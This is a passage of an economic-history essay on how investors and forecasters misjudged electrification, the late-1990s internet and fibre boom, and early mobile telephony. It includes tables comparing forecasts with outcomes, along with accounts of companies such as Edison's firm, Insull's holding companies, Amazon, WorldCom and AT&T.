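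Investors then became too pessimistic. For the next decade, new investment in the industry rarely exceeded a fifth of the 1882 rate. Robert Hammond had been the Brush system's best salesman and was arguably the most competent electrical engineer in Britain, but he closed his company in 1885 because everyone he asked for funding thought electricity was too risky. By the early 1890s, American and German manufacturers dominated the industry. Around 1920, nearly forty years after the boom, only about one British home in ten had electricity.

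### Three ways to drive a factory

Edison opened his Manhattan station in September 1882. By the turn of the century only 3% of American homes used electric lighting, and the share did not reach half until the 1920s, according to Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Factories, which had probably first used electric motors in 1883, took almost as long. Devine gives the following figures for American manufacturing, with the productivity columns rescaled here so that 1899 is 100:

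| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Electricity had overtaken steam by 1919, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s. Output per hour, which had been growing by 12% to 14% a decade, grew by 72%. Output per unit of capital rose by half after falling for decades. The way steam-powered factories worked helps explain the delay.

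A typical factory had one large steam engine that turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The shafts turned all day no matter how few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Estimates of the power used just to turn the shafts ranged from a third to three-quarters of the engine's output.

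At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but its factory floor had not changed.

In the next arrangement, group drive, several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. A department could stop its own shaft when it had no work, and a breakdown affected only one group. Architects could also put workshops in separate wings, which would have been awkward to reach with belts from a single engine.

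Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel for generating power was only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making most goods, so the saving was 0.1% to 0.75% of the total cost, too little to justify rebuilding a factory.

The large gains came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a manufacturer could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less far. Cranes could move freely under the ceiling, rooms were brighter and cleaner, and machines ran at steadier speeds. A factory could also expand without extending its shafts. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. Salesmen had promised savings on coal, but customers found that those savings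 hardly mattered. S. M. Vauclain of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts. These reports came from early adopters speaking at engineering meetings, so the gains were probably larger than an average factory would have achieved. Still, specialists understood the main benefit about twenty years before it appeared in the national statistics.

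### Why owners kept their steam engines

A manufacturer with a working steam-powered factory had already paid for it. Suppose labour, materials and fuel for each batch of goods cost $90 in a steam-powered factory and $80 in an electric one, and that building a new factory of either kind adds $15 a batch. A company that needs a new factory will choose electric, at $95 a batch instead of $105. But the owner of the existing steam-powered factory compares $95 with $90, and is right to wait until that factory wears out or demand requires another one.

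Unit drive was also expensive to install. Every motor had to be strong enough for the heaviest work its machine would do, while a motor shared by a group had to handle only the group's average load plus a margin. Together, the separate motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of a single shared one. In 1926, General Electric's F. H. Penney still found it hard to choose between the two methods without knowing the details of the factory.

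Machine tools were also poorly suited to motors, because toolmakers had designed them for belts and pulleys. By 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range. That year the engineer F. B. Duncan called for a complete redesign of machine tools around the motor, but a textbook published in 1928 still described building the motor in as only a "trend". Many factories also had no access to cheap electricity from a utility until the 1910s, and small firms could not afford their own generators. Some utilities tried to speed up adoption. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation free, because customers often did not know how to benefit from them.

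### Paul David's explanation, and its limits

The economic historian Paul David made this history famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which used it to explain why American productivity statistics did not yet show much benefit from computers. In a passage that Pethokoukis quotes, David attributes the slow electrification of factories largely to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Even after the principle was clear, engineers and architects had to work out the details for many different industries and places, and training enough people took time. On this account, the technology's benefits depended on complementary investment, most of which had to wait until the 1920s, when companies were building many new factories.

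David and Wright (2003) test the idea in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* using total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, and in the exception, transport equipment, it had already been unusually fast in the previous decade. Such a broad improvement suggests a common cause. The industries that electrified most also tended to see the largest gains in output per unit of capital.

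Scarcer labour was another possible common cause, alongside electricity. Mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year before 1914, stopped during the war, and Congress then restricted it in the early 1920s. Relative to general prices, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than they had been ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to economise on labour and became choosier about whom they hired. David and Wright think that electrification and the change in the labour market reinforced each other. If they are right, forecasting the timing in 1900 would have required foreseeing a war and a change in immigration law, as well as understanding motors.

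The evidence for unit drive is also indirect. Nobody collected national figures on how many factories used it, so Devine dated its spread from engineering debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of utilities. The economic historians Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer later re-estimated American productivity growth for 1899 to 1941 and found that it came from many different innovations rather than one dominant technology such as electricity. David's explanation for why factories electrified slowly is better supported than the claim that electrification caused most of the boom of the 1920s, because his explanation rests on the costs that owners faced, while the claim about the boom rests on several things happening at the same time.

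### Edison's current and Edison's company

Edison's stations supplied direct current, which flows in one direction, at a low voltage. They could serve only customers within about a mile because too much power was lost in the wires over longer distances. To deliver power P at voltage V, a wire must carry a current of P/V, and the power it loses as heat is the square of the current times the wire's resistance R, or P²R/V². Raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the loss to a hundredth. In the 1880s, the practical way to raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again for customers was to use transformers. These work only with alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. The industrialist George Westinghouse built a business on alternating current from 1886, and Edison campaigned against alternating current as deadly.

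Direct current nevertheless supplied almost all electric drive in factories until after 1900, mainly because the speed of a direct-current motor was easy to vary. Nikola Tesla invented an alternating-current motor in 1888, and Westinghouse began selling it four years later. It was smaller and cheaper and did not spark, but its speed was very hard to vary. This mattered less as factories bought more machines that did a single job at a nearly constant speed. Utilities also increasingly supplied alternating current after a large power station opened at Niagara Falls in 1895. Someone who predicted in 1888 that alternating current would win would have been right, but it took well over a decade to do so in factories.

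Edison lost control of the company that bore his name before this contest was over. In 1892 it merged with a rival, Thomson-Houston, in a deal backed by the banker J. P. Morgan. Thomson-Houston's managers ran the combined company and dropped Edison's name, calling it General Electric. In 1893 General Electric proposed alternating current for a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, and won the contract although its bid was the highest. Charles Brush also profited from the consolidation, which bore out *The Economist*'s forecast of who would get rich. He had sold his American business to Thomson-Houston for $3.3 million in 1889, the same year that the remains of Anglo-American Brush were reorganised in London.

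### Central stations and Samuel Insull

Around 1900, it was not obvious that factories would buy their electricity from utilities. Over the next few years they built many steam-powered generators of their own, and in 1909 factory-owned generators still ran 64% of the electric motor capacity in American factories. By 1919 utilities supplied 57% of that capacity, so a forecast extrapolated from the century's first decade would have wrongly favored the companies that sold generators to factories.

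The steam turbine gave central stations a large advantage over generators in individual factories, provided that the stations had enough customers, because big turbines were much cheaper per unit of power than small ones. Samuel Insull, a former secretary of Edison's who ran Commonwealth Edison in Chicago, gained customers by merging small utilities into one large system. Utilities also benefited from serving both factories and homes, because factories used power during the day, when homes needed little for lighting.

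Insull went on to control utilities across much of the country through holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. His holding companies were stacked in several layers and borrowed heavily. In a hypothetical example, a power company owns $100 million of assets and has borrowed half of the money to buy them. A holding company buys its $50 million of shares, again borrowing half, and a second holding company buys the first one's $25 million of shares in the same way. Investors in the top company have put in $12.5 million and control $100 million of assets. But if those assets lose 12.5% of their value, the top company's shares are worth nothing.

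Insull's real structure was far more complicated, but it had the same weakness, and his main holding companies collapsed in 1932 during the Depression. Their shareholders lost almost everything, although the power stations kept running and selling electricity. Insull fled to Europe, but the American authorities brought him back, and juries acquitted him of fraud. Holding companies like his had channelled investment into the regional networks that supplied factories with cheap power, so these investors had helped pay for the productivity boom of the 1920s.

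## The internet boom, 1995 to 2005

In the late 1990s, American investors backed companies that sold goods or advertising online and companies that laid fibre-optic cables to carry the traffic. They were right that people would shop online and that the traffic would keep growing, but they lost a great deal of money. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, peaked at 5,048 on 10 March 2000, fell 78% by October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015.

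The online start-ups, or dot-coms, got most of the attention, but telecommunications received far more investment. *Technology manias* (Odlyzko, 2008) estimates real investment at $10 billion to $20 billion in the dot-coms and about $150 billion, or 1.5% of a year's output, in American telecommunications. It estimates that the Railway Mania of the 1840s cost Britain 40% of a year's output.

### Forecasts of users, shopping and advertising

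The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* (April 1998) recorded informed estimates of when a billion people would be online. Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, thought it might happen as early as 2000. Others doubted that poor countries would have the telephone lines by then and considered 2005 possible. The internet had about 361 million users in 2000, according to Quartz, and passed a billion in about 2005. By the mid-2020s it had more than five billion.

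Forecasts of American online shopping varied much more. At the low end, the research firm Forrester and the investment bank Robertson Stephens expected $7 billion a year by 2000. Morgan Stanley analysts estimated from the size of the mail-order business that sales could reach $115 billion in five to eight years.

The low forecast of $7 billion failed almost at once. *The Emerging Digital Economy II* (Henry, Cooke et al.) reported in June 1999 that sales in 1998 had already exceeded it by nearly half. Forecasters now expected $40 billion to $80 billion by 2002. "Nobody believed any of this before holiday '98," the Forrester analyst Seema Williams told Business 2.0.

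After that surprise, forecasters overcorrected and predicted too much growth. In 1999, Forrester published *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004*. In July 2000, Insurance Journal (2000) reported that another research firm, Giga, forecast $233 billion for 2004. Later in 2000, Forrester's *The web and web enabled devices will generate 269 billion in sales* gave a forecast for 2005. Forrester had also predicted in 1997 that online advertising would reach $8.1 billion by 2002. InternetNews' *$33 Billion in Online Advertising by 2004* reports Forrester's 1999 forecast, of which about $22 billion was for the United States.

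The table compares these forecasts with what happened. The retail results are official figures, mostly from the Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2004*, and the advertising results come from the industry's own annual count.

| Forecast | Made in | Amount and target year | Result in target year | Result as % of forecast | Roughly when reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World users (Negroponte) | 1998 | 1 billion, 2000 | 361 million | 36% | 2005 |
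| US online retail (Forrester, Robertson Stephens) | 1997 | $7bn, 2000 | $28bn | 400% | 1998 |
| US online retail (Morgan Stanley) | 1997 | $115bn, 2005 at the latest | $88bn | 77% | 2007 |
| US online retail (several firms) | 1999 | $40bn–$80bn, 2002 | $44bn | 55%–110% | 2002 |
| US online retail (Forrester) | 1999 | $184bn, 2004 | $71bn | 39% | 2011 |
| US online retail (Giga) | 2000 | $233bn, 2004 | $71bn | 30% | 2013 |
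| US online retail (Forrester) | 2000 | $269bn, 2005 | $88bn | 33% | 2014 |
| US online advertising (Forrester) | 1997 | $8.1bn, 2002 | $6.0bn | 74% | 2000 |
| US online advertising (Forrester) | 1999 | $22bn, 2004 | $9.6bn | 43% | 2008 |

Every forecast was right about direction. All but two were too high for the target year, and the forecasts made closest to the peak had the largest errors. The three largest retail forecasts came true seven to nine years late. Few dot-coms had enough cash to last an extra seven months, and at a discount rate of 10%, a seven-year delay cuts the value of a business by about half.

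Forrester's 1999 forecast was wrong because it assumed too high a growth rate. Going from $20.2 billion to $184 billion in five years required growth of 56% a year. The Census Bureau's figures show growth of 26.4% a year from 2000 to 2004, which would have turned $20.2 billion into $65 billion over five years. That was still very fast, and growth lasted long enough that sales eventually far exceeded all the forecasts. American online retail sales reached $1.23 trillion in 2025, according to the Census Bureau. PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) puts their share of retail spending at nearly 18% by the third quarter of 2026.

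The score for the 2002 advertising forecast depends heavily on which year's spending is used. Advertisers spent $8.1 billion online in 2000, so the forecast came true two years early. Then many of the dot-coms that had been buying the ads went bankrupt, and spending fell to $6.0 billion in 2002. It had reached $294.6 billion by 2025, according to IAB and PwC's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026).

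### How definitions change the score

The official retail figures exclude online travel, ticket agencies and financial brokers, according to MediaPost's *Commerce Department Reports Rise In Online Retail* (2004). Forrester counted travel, so comparing its forecast with those figures makes it look less accurate than it was. Forrester's own later estimate for 2004, reported in RetailWire's *Online Retailing*, was $145 billion, which is 79% of its forecast. But Forrester had previously counted $95.7 billion for 2003 and expected 19% annual growth, which implies only about $114 billion for 2004, or 62% of the forecast. It probably widened its definition between the two estimates.

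Even estimates of current online sales differed. Forrester put online retail sales in 1999 at about $20 billion and Giga put them at $25 billion, while ClickZ's *Maybe the End Can Wait* reported $33.1 billion from a survey by the Boston Consulting Group and a trade association.

Trade between businesses is the most misleading case. In December 1998 Forrester predicted that American companies would sell each other $1.3 trillion of goods online by 2003, and the Census Bureau's figure for that year is $1.6 trillion. But the web marketplaces that had excited investors accounted for only a small part of that total. About 85% of wholesalers' online sales went through electronic data interchange, a way for companies' computers to exchange orders, mostly on private networks, that was in use long before the web. By one estimate, American businesses had already traded $500 billion that way in 1996.

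### The expected winners and the actual ones

Forecasters knew that most dot-coms would fail. Giga expected only a few online retailers to survive, and Forrester thought the winners would be well-known retailers that already had shops and warehouses. Walmart eventually became a large online seller, but Amazon, which had no shops, became by far the largest.

Amazon's shares fell 94%, from a closing peak of $106.69 in December 1999 to $5.97 in September 2001. Its sales kept growing, from $1.6 billion in 1999 to $3.1 billion in 2001. The company had borrowed almost $700 million from European investors in February 2000, weeks before the market turned, and might not have survived without that money. Someone who bought at the peak had to wait until October 2009 to break even. By the end of 2019 the shares were worth 17 times what that investor had paid, a return of about 15% a year over twenty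 years, but very few people could have known in 1999 that Amazon was the company to hold.

Two of the most admired companies of 1999 declined. AOL, which connected millions of Americans to the internet over their telephone lines, agreed in January 2000 to buy the media group Time Warner with its own highly priced shares. Customers then moved to faster connections from cable and telephone companies, and the combined company lost almost $99 billion in 2002. In the report by PwC and the advertising trade body IAB, IAB's head, David Cohen, calls the merger "one of the great cautionary tales". Yahoo, the most popular guide to the web, was worth about $125 billion at its peak. In 2008, just after Microsoft offered about $45 billion for Yahoo, Odlyzko argued that the company's value alone more than covered the cost of all the failed dot-coms. Verizon bought Yahoo's main business in 2017 for about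 $4.5 billion.

Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, is a purer example of investors paying too much. They were right that it would remain a leading supplier, and its yearly revenue tripled between 2000 and 2025. But in March 2000, when it was briefly the world's most valuable company, its market value was about 200 times its yearly profit. Its shares then fell by almost 90% and did not regain their closing high until December 2025.

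In 2000, Google was two years old and took in $19 million. Yahoo had just hired it to supply search results. By 2005, Google's revenue was $6.1 billion, nearly all from advertising, mostly small text ads that companies bid to place beside search results. A smaller firm, GoTo.com, had been auctioning such ads since 1998. That same year, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had written that search engines funded by advertising would inevitably favour advertisers over users. Odlyzko quotes the passage to show that people can be wrong about their own business and still succeed.

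He also recalls that in 2000 people widely thought there was no business in online search or advertising. They cannot all have thought so, since in 1999 Forrester forecast $33 billion of online advertising. But forecasters did fail to see which kinds of advertising would matter. In 2025 search brought in 39% of American online advertising revenue, and social media brought in $117.7 billion. Facebook, which became the largest social network, did not exist until 2004, and investors could not buy Google's shares on the stock market until August of that year.

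In 1995, Bill Gates of Microsoft predicted that television viewers would be able to watch any programme at any time. Quartz notes that he expected cable and telephone companies to provide the service. Netflix, which did not yet exist, led the change instead.

### Ideas that failed first

Webvan, an online grocer, signed a $1 billion contract for automated warehouses in 1999, just after it started making deliveries. Investors valued the company at about $8 billion on its first day of trading that November. Customers ordered far too little to keep the warehouses busy, and Webvan went bankrupt in July 2001 after losing more than $800 million.

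The British supermarket chain Tesco was delivering groceries in the same years, and its service survived. Its staff picked online orders from the shelves of existing shops, so it needed little new equipment and could grow with demand. Instacart used much the same method in the United States from 2012, with freelance shoppers who received instructions on their smartphones. The company was worth about $10 billion when its shares began trading in 2023. Amazon hired several former Webvan managers for its own grocery service, and in 2012 it bought a warehouse robot company whose founder had also worked at Webvan.

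Kozmo, which promised to deliver snacks and films within an hour, closed in 2001, but DoorDash built a large business in fast local delivery after 2013. Pets.com failed at selling pet supplies online before Chewy succeeded. Both later companies started when far more customers had fast connections and were used to paying online, and by DoorDash's launch many also carried smartphones. The first companies would have had to wait a decade for these conditions or pay to create many of them themselves. Such pairs are easy to find in hindsight, though, and plenty of the failed ideas of 1999 have never worked.

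### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The companies laying cable had their own forecast. UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom, ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance links between cities. In 1997 a paper by the software company Inktomi credited UUNET with an estimate that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The Department of Commerce repeated the estimate in a 1998 report, which named UUNET in one chapter but stated the claim as fact in the introduction, with the source in an endnote. The Associated Press then told newspaper readers that "the government said" traffic was doubling every 100 days.

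*Internet growth*, a late 2000 paper by Odlyzko, found that traffic had doubled every 100 days only for a short period in 1995 and 1996. Before and after, it had roughly doubled each year. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of almost 2,000, while traffic that doubles each year grows by a factor of 8. A network built for three years of the faster growth would have had about 250 times the capacity it needed.

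Anyone could have checked the claim with arithmetic. The main American backbone carried about 15 terabytes (trillion bytes) a month at the end of 1994. By 2000, a slightly faster version of the claim was common, which had traffic doubling every three months. Six years of growth at that rate would have multiplied the 1994 traffic by almost 17 million. Odlyzko calculated that each of 500 million users would then have received 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most people used modems that received at most 28,000 bits a second, and they used them for less than an hour a day.

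Much of the confusion came from mixing up traffic and capacity. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko traced the claim to UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. In a talk in May 2000, O'Dell said that the capacity of UUNET's network, multiplied by distance, doubled every four months. At the end of that year he wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. Odlyzko also found a published discussion in which a telecommunications expert asked about traffic and John Sidgmore, a UUNET executive, answered about capacity, apparently without either man noticing. Jessica Yu, who had worked at UUNET, gave a different explanation in an email that Min (2010) quotes. She wrote that O'Dell had meant UUNET's own traffic, and that listeners had wrongly applied his figure to the whole internet.

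O'Dell's capacity figures should have worried investors. If capacity grows eightfold in a year and traffic only doubles, the share of the network in use falls by three-quarters.

The claim lasted because few people had data to check it. The government stopped running the backbone in 1995, and private operators kept their figures secret. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, noted that reliable evidence took five years to emerge, mainly from sales of equipment and network capacity. Odlyzko admitted that some of his own evidence was circumstantial. One consulting firm thought traffic was tripling each year, which would mean 27-fold growth over three years, more than Odlyzko's eightfold but far below 2,000-fold.

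An accurate estimate of internet traffic growth was available before most of the spending on cable. In October 1998, Coffman and Odlyzko put it at about 100% a year in *The size and growth rate of the internet*. The cable company Global Crossing also told investors that traffic doubled each year, while WorldCom told them that it grew tenfold. Odlyzko lists that contradiction among the warning signs that Wall Street ignored. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of Level 3, another cable company, was still telling analysts that traffic doubled every three or four months and that the supply of fibre could not possibly keep up.

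The myth that the internet grew 16-fold each year may also have pushed up dot-com shares. With growth that fast, the first company into any market might become impossible to catch, so investors could justify almost any price for getting there first. But Odlyzko argues that most new online products still needed about a decade to spread, much as products had before the internet.

### How better equipment deepened the glut

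A fibre is a strand of glass that carries data as flashes of light. In the mid-1990s a strand usually carried one beam, at up to 2.5 billion bits a second. Engineers then learned to send many beams of different colours down the same strand and separate them at the far end, a method called wavelength-division multiplexing. They also made each beam carry data faster. By 2000 the best commercial systems could send 160 colours at 10 billion bits a second each, for a total of 1,600 billion bits a second, or 640 times as much as before.

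Traffic doubled four times between the end of 1996 and the end of 2000, so a cable that was exactly full at the start, with one beam on each strand, would have had to carry 16 times as much by the end. With the best new equipment it could carry 640 times as much, so one-fortieth of its strands could have handled the traffic of 2000. Filling the rest would have taken more than five further years at that rate. Real cables did less well because some older fibre could not handle the fastest equipment. But a company that already owned cable could usually add capacity by changing the equipment at the ends, without digging another trench.

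New companies had no cable, so they had to dig trenches and lay their own. Digging was the expensive part and extra strands of fibre were cheap, so they laid far more than they needed at first. By one count in 2002, companies were using less than 3% of the long-distance fibre in the United States. That figure overstates the waste, since it made sense to lay spare strands while the trench was open. But several companies had dug along the same routes, each expecting a large share of the same traffic, and each could multiply its capacity whenever it liked. Prices on busy routes fell by roughly 90% within a few years.

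Investors in cable backed a technology that improved faster than they expected, and the improvement hurt them. Companies sold capacity on undersea cables in 25-year contracts, but a customer whose traffic doubled each year would need eight times as much capacity after three years. Odlyzko concluded that such a contract was useful for only about three years.

Odlyzko's records from the Swiss university network are evidence against some people's belief that traffic was growing slowly only because the links were too small, and would surge once there was room. The network's link to the United States was badly congested in late 1998. When the operators tripled its capacity, traffic grew a little faster for a short time and then returned to its usual rate of growth. Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic on the link grew about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold.

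### Bankruptcies, and who used the cable

Odlyzko estimates that about $100 billion of the spending on long-distance fibre was wasted. European telephone companies spent about $150 billion on mobile licences in 2000, but that money went to governments and paid for no infrastructure.

Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Two other builders of American networks, Williams Communications and XO, followed within months. WorldCom filed in July 2002, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history, after admitting it had hidden billions of dollars of costs. Odlyzko thinks false accounting postponed the collapse by about a year, as it had in the Railway Mania.

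The cables stayed in the ground, and the next owners got them cheaply. A Singaporean company paid $250 million for a majority of Global Crossing, and Verizon bought what remained of WorldCom for about $8.5 billion. Level 3, whose shares had lost more than 95% of their value, avoided bankruptcy and bought rival networks, including Global Crossing's in 2011. From about 2005 Google acquired unused fibre to link its data centres. YouTube, which started in 2005, and Netflix, which began streaming films in 2007, both benefited from very cheap long-distance capacity. In 2024 Lumen, which by then owned Level 3's network, announced $5 billion of new orders, which it attributed mainly to demand from AI.

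The glut was much less useful to households because it was in the links between cities, while most homes still connected through slow telephone wires. Replacing those wires took many more years and much more investment.

### Sceptics and optimists

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and computer security expert, argued in *Newsweek* in 1995 that online shopping would not work. People wanted to handle goods and talk to a salesperson, he wrote, and there was no safe way to pay. He also said that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. Amazon opened that July, and Stoll later called the article a "howler".

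Many of Stoll's objections accurately described the internet in 1995, but he treated the problems as permanent. In 1996 almost three-quarters of the online customers of the florist 1-800-Flowers worried about the security of their credit cards. By the end of 1997 fewer than a third did, according to company figures that the Department of Commerce cited. Someone who believed Stoll would have stayed out of internet shares and avoided the crash, but would also have expected Amazon to fail.

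The best-known optimists were Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden, whose 1997 *Wired* cover story "The Long Boom" described 25 years of worldwide prosperity driven by technology and open markets. They expected people to land on Mars by 2020 and Russia to have a solid economy by about 2005. They also listed ten things that might spoil the boom, including an uncontrollable plague. In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Karpf criticises Leyden for later writing that all ten had happened in some form without stopping the boom, a claim that makes it hard to know what would have counted against the forecast.

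As evidence, Leyden cited the growth in internet users from 25 million to 4 billion and the rise in the Dow Jones index from 5,000 in 1995 to 30,000 by 2020. The forecast was right about the direction and size of the growth in internet users. The Dow's rise works out at 7.4% a year before dividends, which is close to what American shares have returned over the past century, so it is weak evidence of a special boom.

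The sceptics who did best questioned share prices rather than the technology, so they could be right even if the internet succeeded. Warren Buffett argued in 1999 that cars and aeroplanes had changed the world but earned most of their investors poor returns. On 14 March 2000, four days after the Nasdaq's peak, the finance professor Jeremy Siegel wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that large technology companies priced at more than 100 times their earnings, such as Cisco, were a bad bet. The following week *Barron's* published an estimate that at least 51 of 207 internet companies would run out of cash within a year.

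Their timing was partly luck. In December 1996, when the Nasdaq stood at about 1,300, Alan Greenspan, the head of the American central bank, had asked whether "irrational exuberance" was driving up share prices. The index almost quadrupled over the next three years, which would have ruined most people who had borrowed to bet against it. In October 2002 it fell to 1,114.

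## Mobile phones and the mobile internet, 1980 to 2015

In the early 1980s, most people in the American telephone industry expected no more than a few million mobile phone subscribers by 2000, but there were more than a hundred million. In 2000, European operators paid about €100 billion for licences to sell mobile internet access, which took most of a decade to become a large business. Nokia and BlackBerry, which looked like the strongest smartphone makers in 2007, had almost no smartphone sales by 2015.

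### The forecast of 900,000 subscribers

Early mobile telephone systems covered a whole city from one powerful transmitter, so each radio channel could carry only one call at a time. A cellular network divides the city into small areas, or cells, each with a weak transmitter, so callers a few miles apart can use the same channel at the same time. AT&T described such a system to the American regulator in 1971, but the regulator took until 1982 to settle who could use which frequencies, according to Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*. Commercial service began in Chicago in October 1983.

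The best-known forecast from this period is that the United States would have only 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. It had 97 million in the middle of that year and 109 million at the end. In the usual version of the story, which WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* tells, the consultancy McKinsey gave AT&T the figure in 1980 and said the business was not worth pursuing.

The 900,000 figure is better documented than its source. The earliest account found so far dates from August 1993, more than a decade after the forecast. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* attributed the figure to an unnamed consultant, whose study had "apparently" persuaded AT&T's executives to play down the technology. Covell's company history, *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, says the cable television entrepreneur Craig McCaw found the same figure in 1981 in projections AT&T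 had filed with the regulator. The two accounts could both be true if AT&T used its consultant's number in the filing. By 1999 *The Economist* was attributing the figure to McKinsey and had recast it as a forecast for the whole world. The newsletter So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024) applies it to smartphones, which did not exist when the forecast was made.

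The forecast probably didn't drive AT&T out of the business either. Davis reports that the conventional estimate in 1982, based on AT&T's trial in Chicago, was that 2% of the population, or more than 4.5 million people, would subscribe. AT&T had set up a subsidiary to build cellular systems across the country, and it won the first licences. Then the antitrust settlement that broke up AT&T in 1984 classed cellular as a local service, so the new regional telephone companies got it. Low expectations may explain why AT&T did not fight harder to keep it.

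Low expectations were common. Early in 1984, Donald Porter, a marketing director at the operator Telephone and Data Systems, predicted "over 2 million subscribers by the end of this century". The prediction seemed boastful at the time, according to *25 YEARS* (2008), a history of the industry by the trade publication RCR Wireless. Subscribers then paid about $3,000 for a phone and more than $100 a month for service.

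At that price, even 900,000 subscribers would have brought in about $1.1 billion a year. That was small next to AT&T's revenue of close to $60 billion, but McCaw's cable company took in only $5 million a year. By Covell's account, the figure that supposedly put AT&T off attracted McCaw. He borrowed heavily to buy licences, which in the early 1980s cost about $4.50 per resident of the area they covered. By 1989 the price had reached $350 per resident. In 1993 AT&T agreed to pay $12.6 billion for McCaw's company to get back into the mobile business.

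### Why the forecasts stayed too low

Forecasters repeatedly raised their numbers and still fell short. RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999) reports that many early estimates were below one million subscribers by 1990, a level the industry reached in 1987. In 1993, analysts joked about those estimates while publishing new ones that were also far too low. One 1993 forecast was 25 million subscribers by 1997, and RCR Wireless elsewhere reports another of about 36 million. RCR Wireless' *60 Million Plus People Will Subscribe to Cellular by 2000, EMCI Predicts* gives a 1995 forecast of 80 million users by 2000, including users of a newer type of mobile service.

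Forecasts from the later 1990s were higher. WardsAuto's *Next revolution a wireless one* reports a speech in which AT&T's chief executive cited a forecast of more than 2 billion mobile phone users worldwide by 2004. Forecasts of data revenue had been too high even earlier. Elon University's collection of old internet predictions quotes a 1994 book in which Bill Eager wrote that American revenue from wireless data could approach $10 billion a year by 2000.

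| Forecast | Made in | Amount and target year | Result in target year | Forecast as % of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US subscribers (AT&T or its consultant) | about 1980 | 0.9 million, 2000 | 109 million | 1% |
| US subscribers (Porter) | 1984 | 2 million, 2000 | 109 million | 2% |
| US subscribers (analysts) | 1993 | 25–36 million, 1997 | 57 million | 44%–63% |
| US subscribers (EMCI) | 1995 | 80 million, 2000 | 109 million | 73% |
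| World subscribers (cited by AT&T's head) | late 1990s | 2 billion, 2004 | 1.8 billion | 114% |
| US wireless data revenue (Eager) | 1994 | $10bn, 2000 | $0.2bn | about 4,700% |

Short-range forecasts were much more accurate. Davis cites a survey of 27 new systems, which after six months averaged 14% more subscribers than their operators had forecast. The long-range forecasts went wrong because a moderate error in the growth rate compounds over many years. The United States had roughly 100,000 subscribers at the end of 1984. Reaching Porter's forecast of 2 million by the end of 2000 required growth of 21% a year, and the actual rate was about 55%.

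Forecasters also underestimated how many people would use mobile phones. They typically counted those who needed a phone for work, such as business travellers and taxi drivers. Benedict Evans, quoted by TheJournal.ie, says that many people used this method in the 1990s and that it gave 10% to 15% of the population. It left out teenagers, who would spend their days texting once phones were cheap. Most early phones were fixed in cars. Marty Cooper, who had worked on Motorola's first portable handsets, recalled that people laughed when he told them that more than half of cellular phones would be portable within five years of the launch.

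### The licence auctions of 2000

By 2000 people in the industry had good reason to distrust cautious forecasts. The number of British mobile subscribers had grown from 1 million in 1992 to 10 million in 1998 and then jumped to 35 million, about 60% of the population (Binmore and Klemperer, 2001, *The Biggest Auction Ever*). Since nearly everyone who wanted a phone would soon have one, operators needed something else to sell. They expected to sell internet access over third-generation (3G) networks, which could carry data much faster.

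Binmore and Klemperer led the team of economists that advised the British government on selling the licences. Thirteen companies began bidding for five licences on 6 March 2000, four days before the Nasdaq's peak. Prices rose until 27 April, when only five bidders remained, and the government collected £22.5 billion, about 2.5% of annual national output. The winners had to pay slightly more than the last bidder to drop out thought a licence was worth. The four companies that already ran British networks were under heavy pressure to win one, but Binmore and Klemperer point out that newcomers, who were under no such pressure, pushed the prices up.

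Six companies paid €50.8 billion in Germany's auction that August, or about €8.4 billion each. Odlyzko (2007) puts the European total at €100 billion. His later figure of $150 billion is probably the same sum at the 2008 exchange rate.

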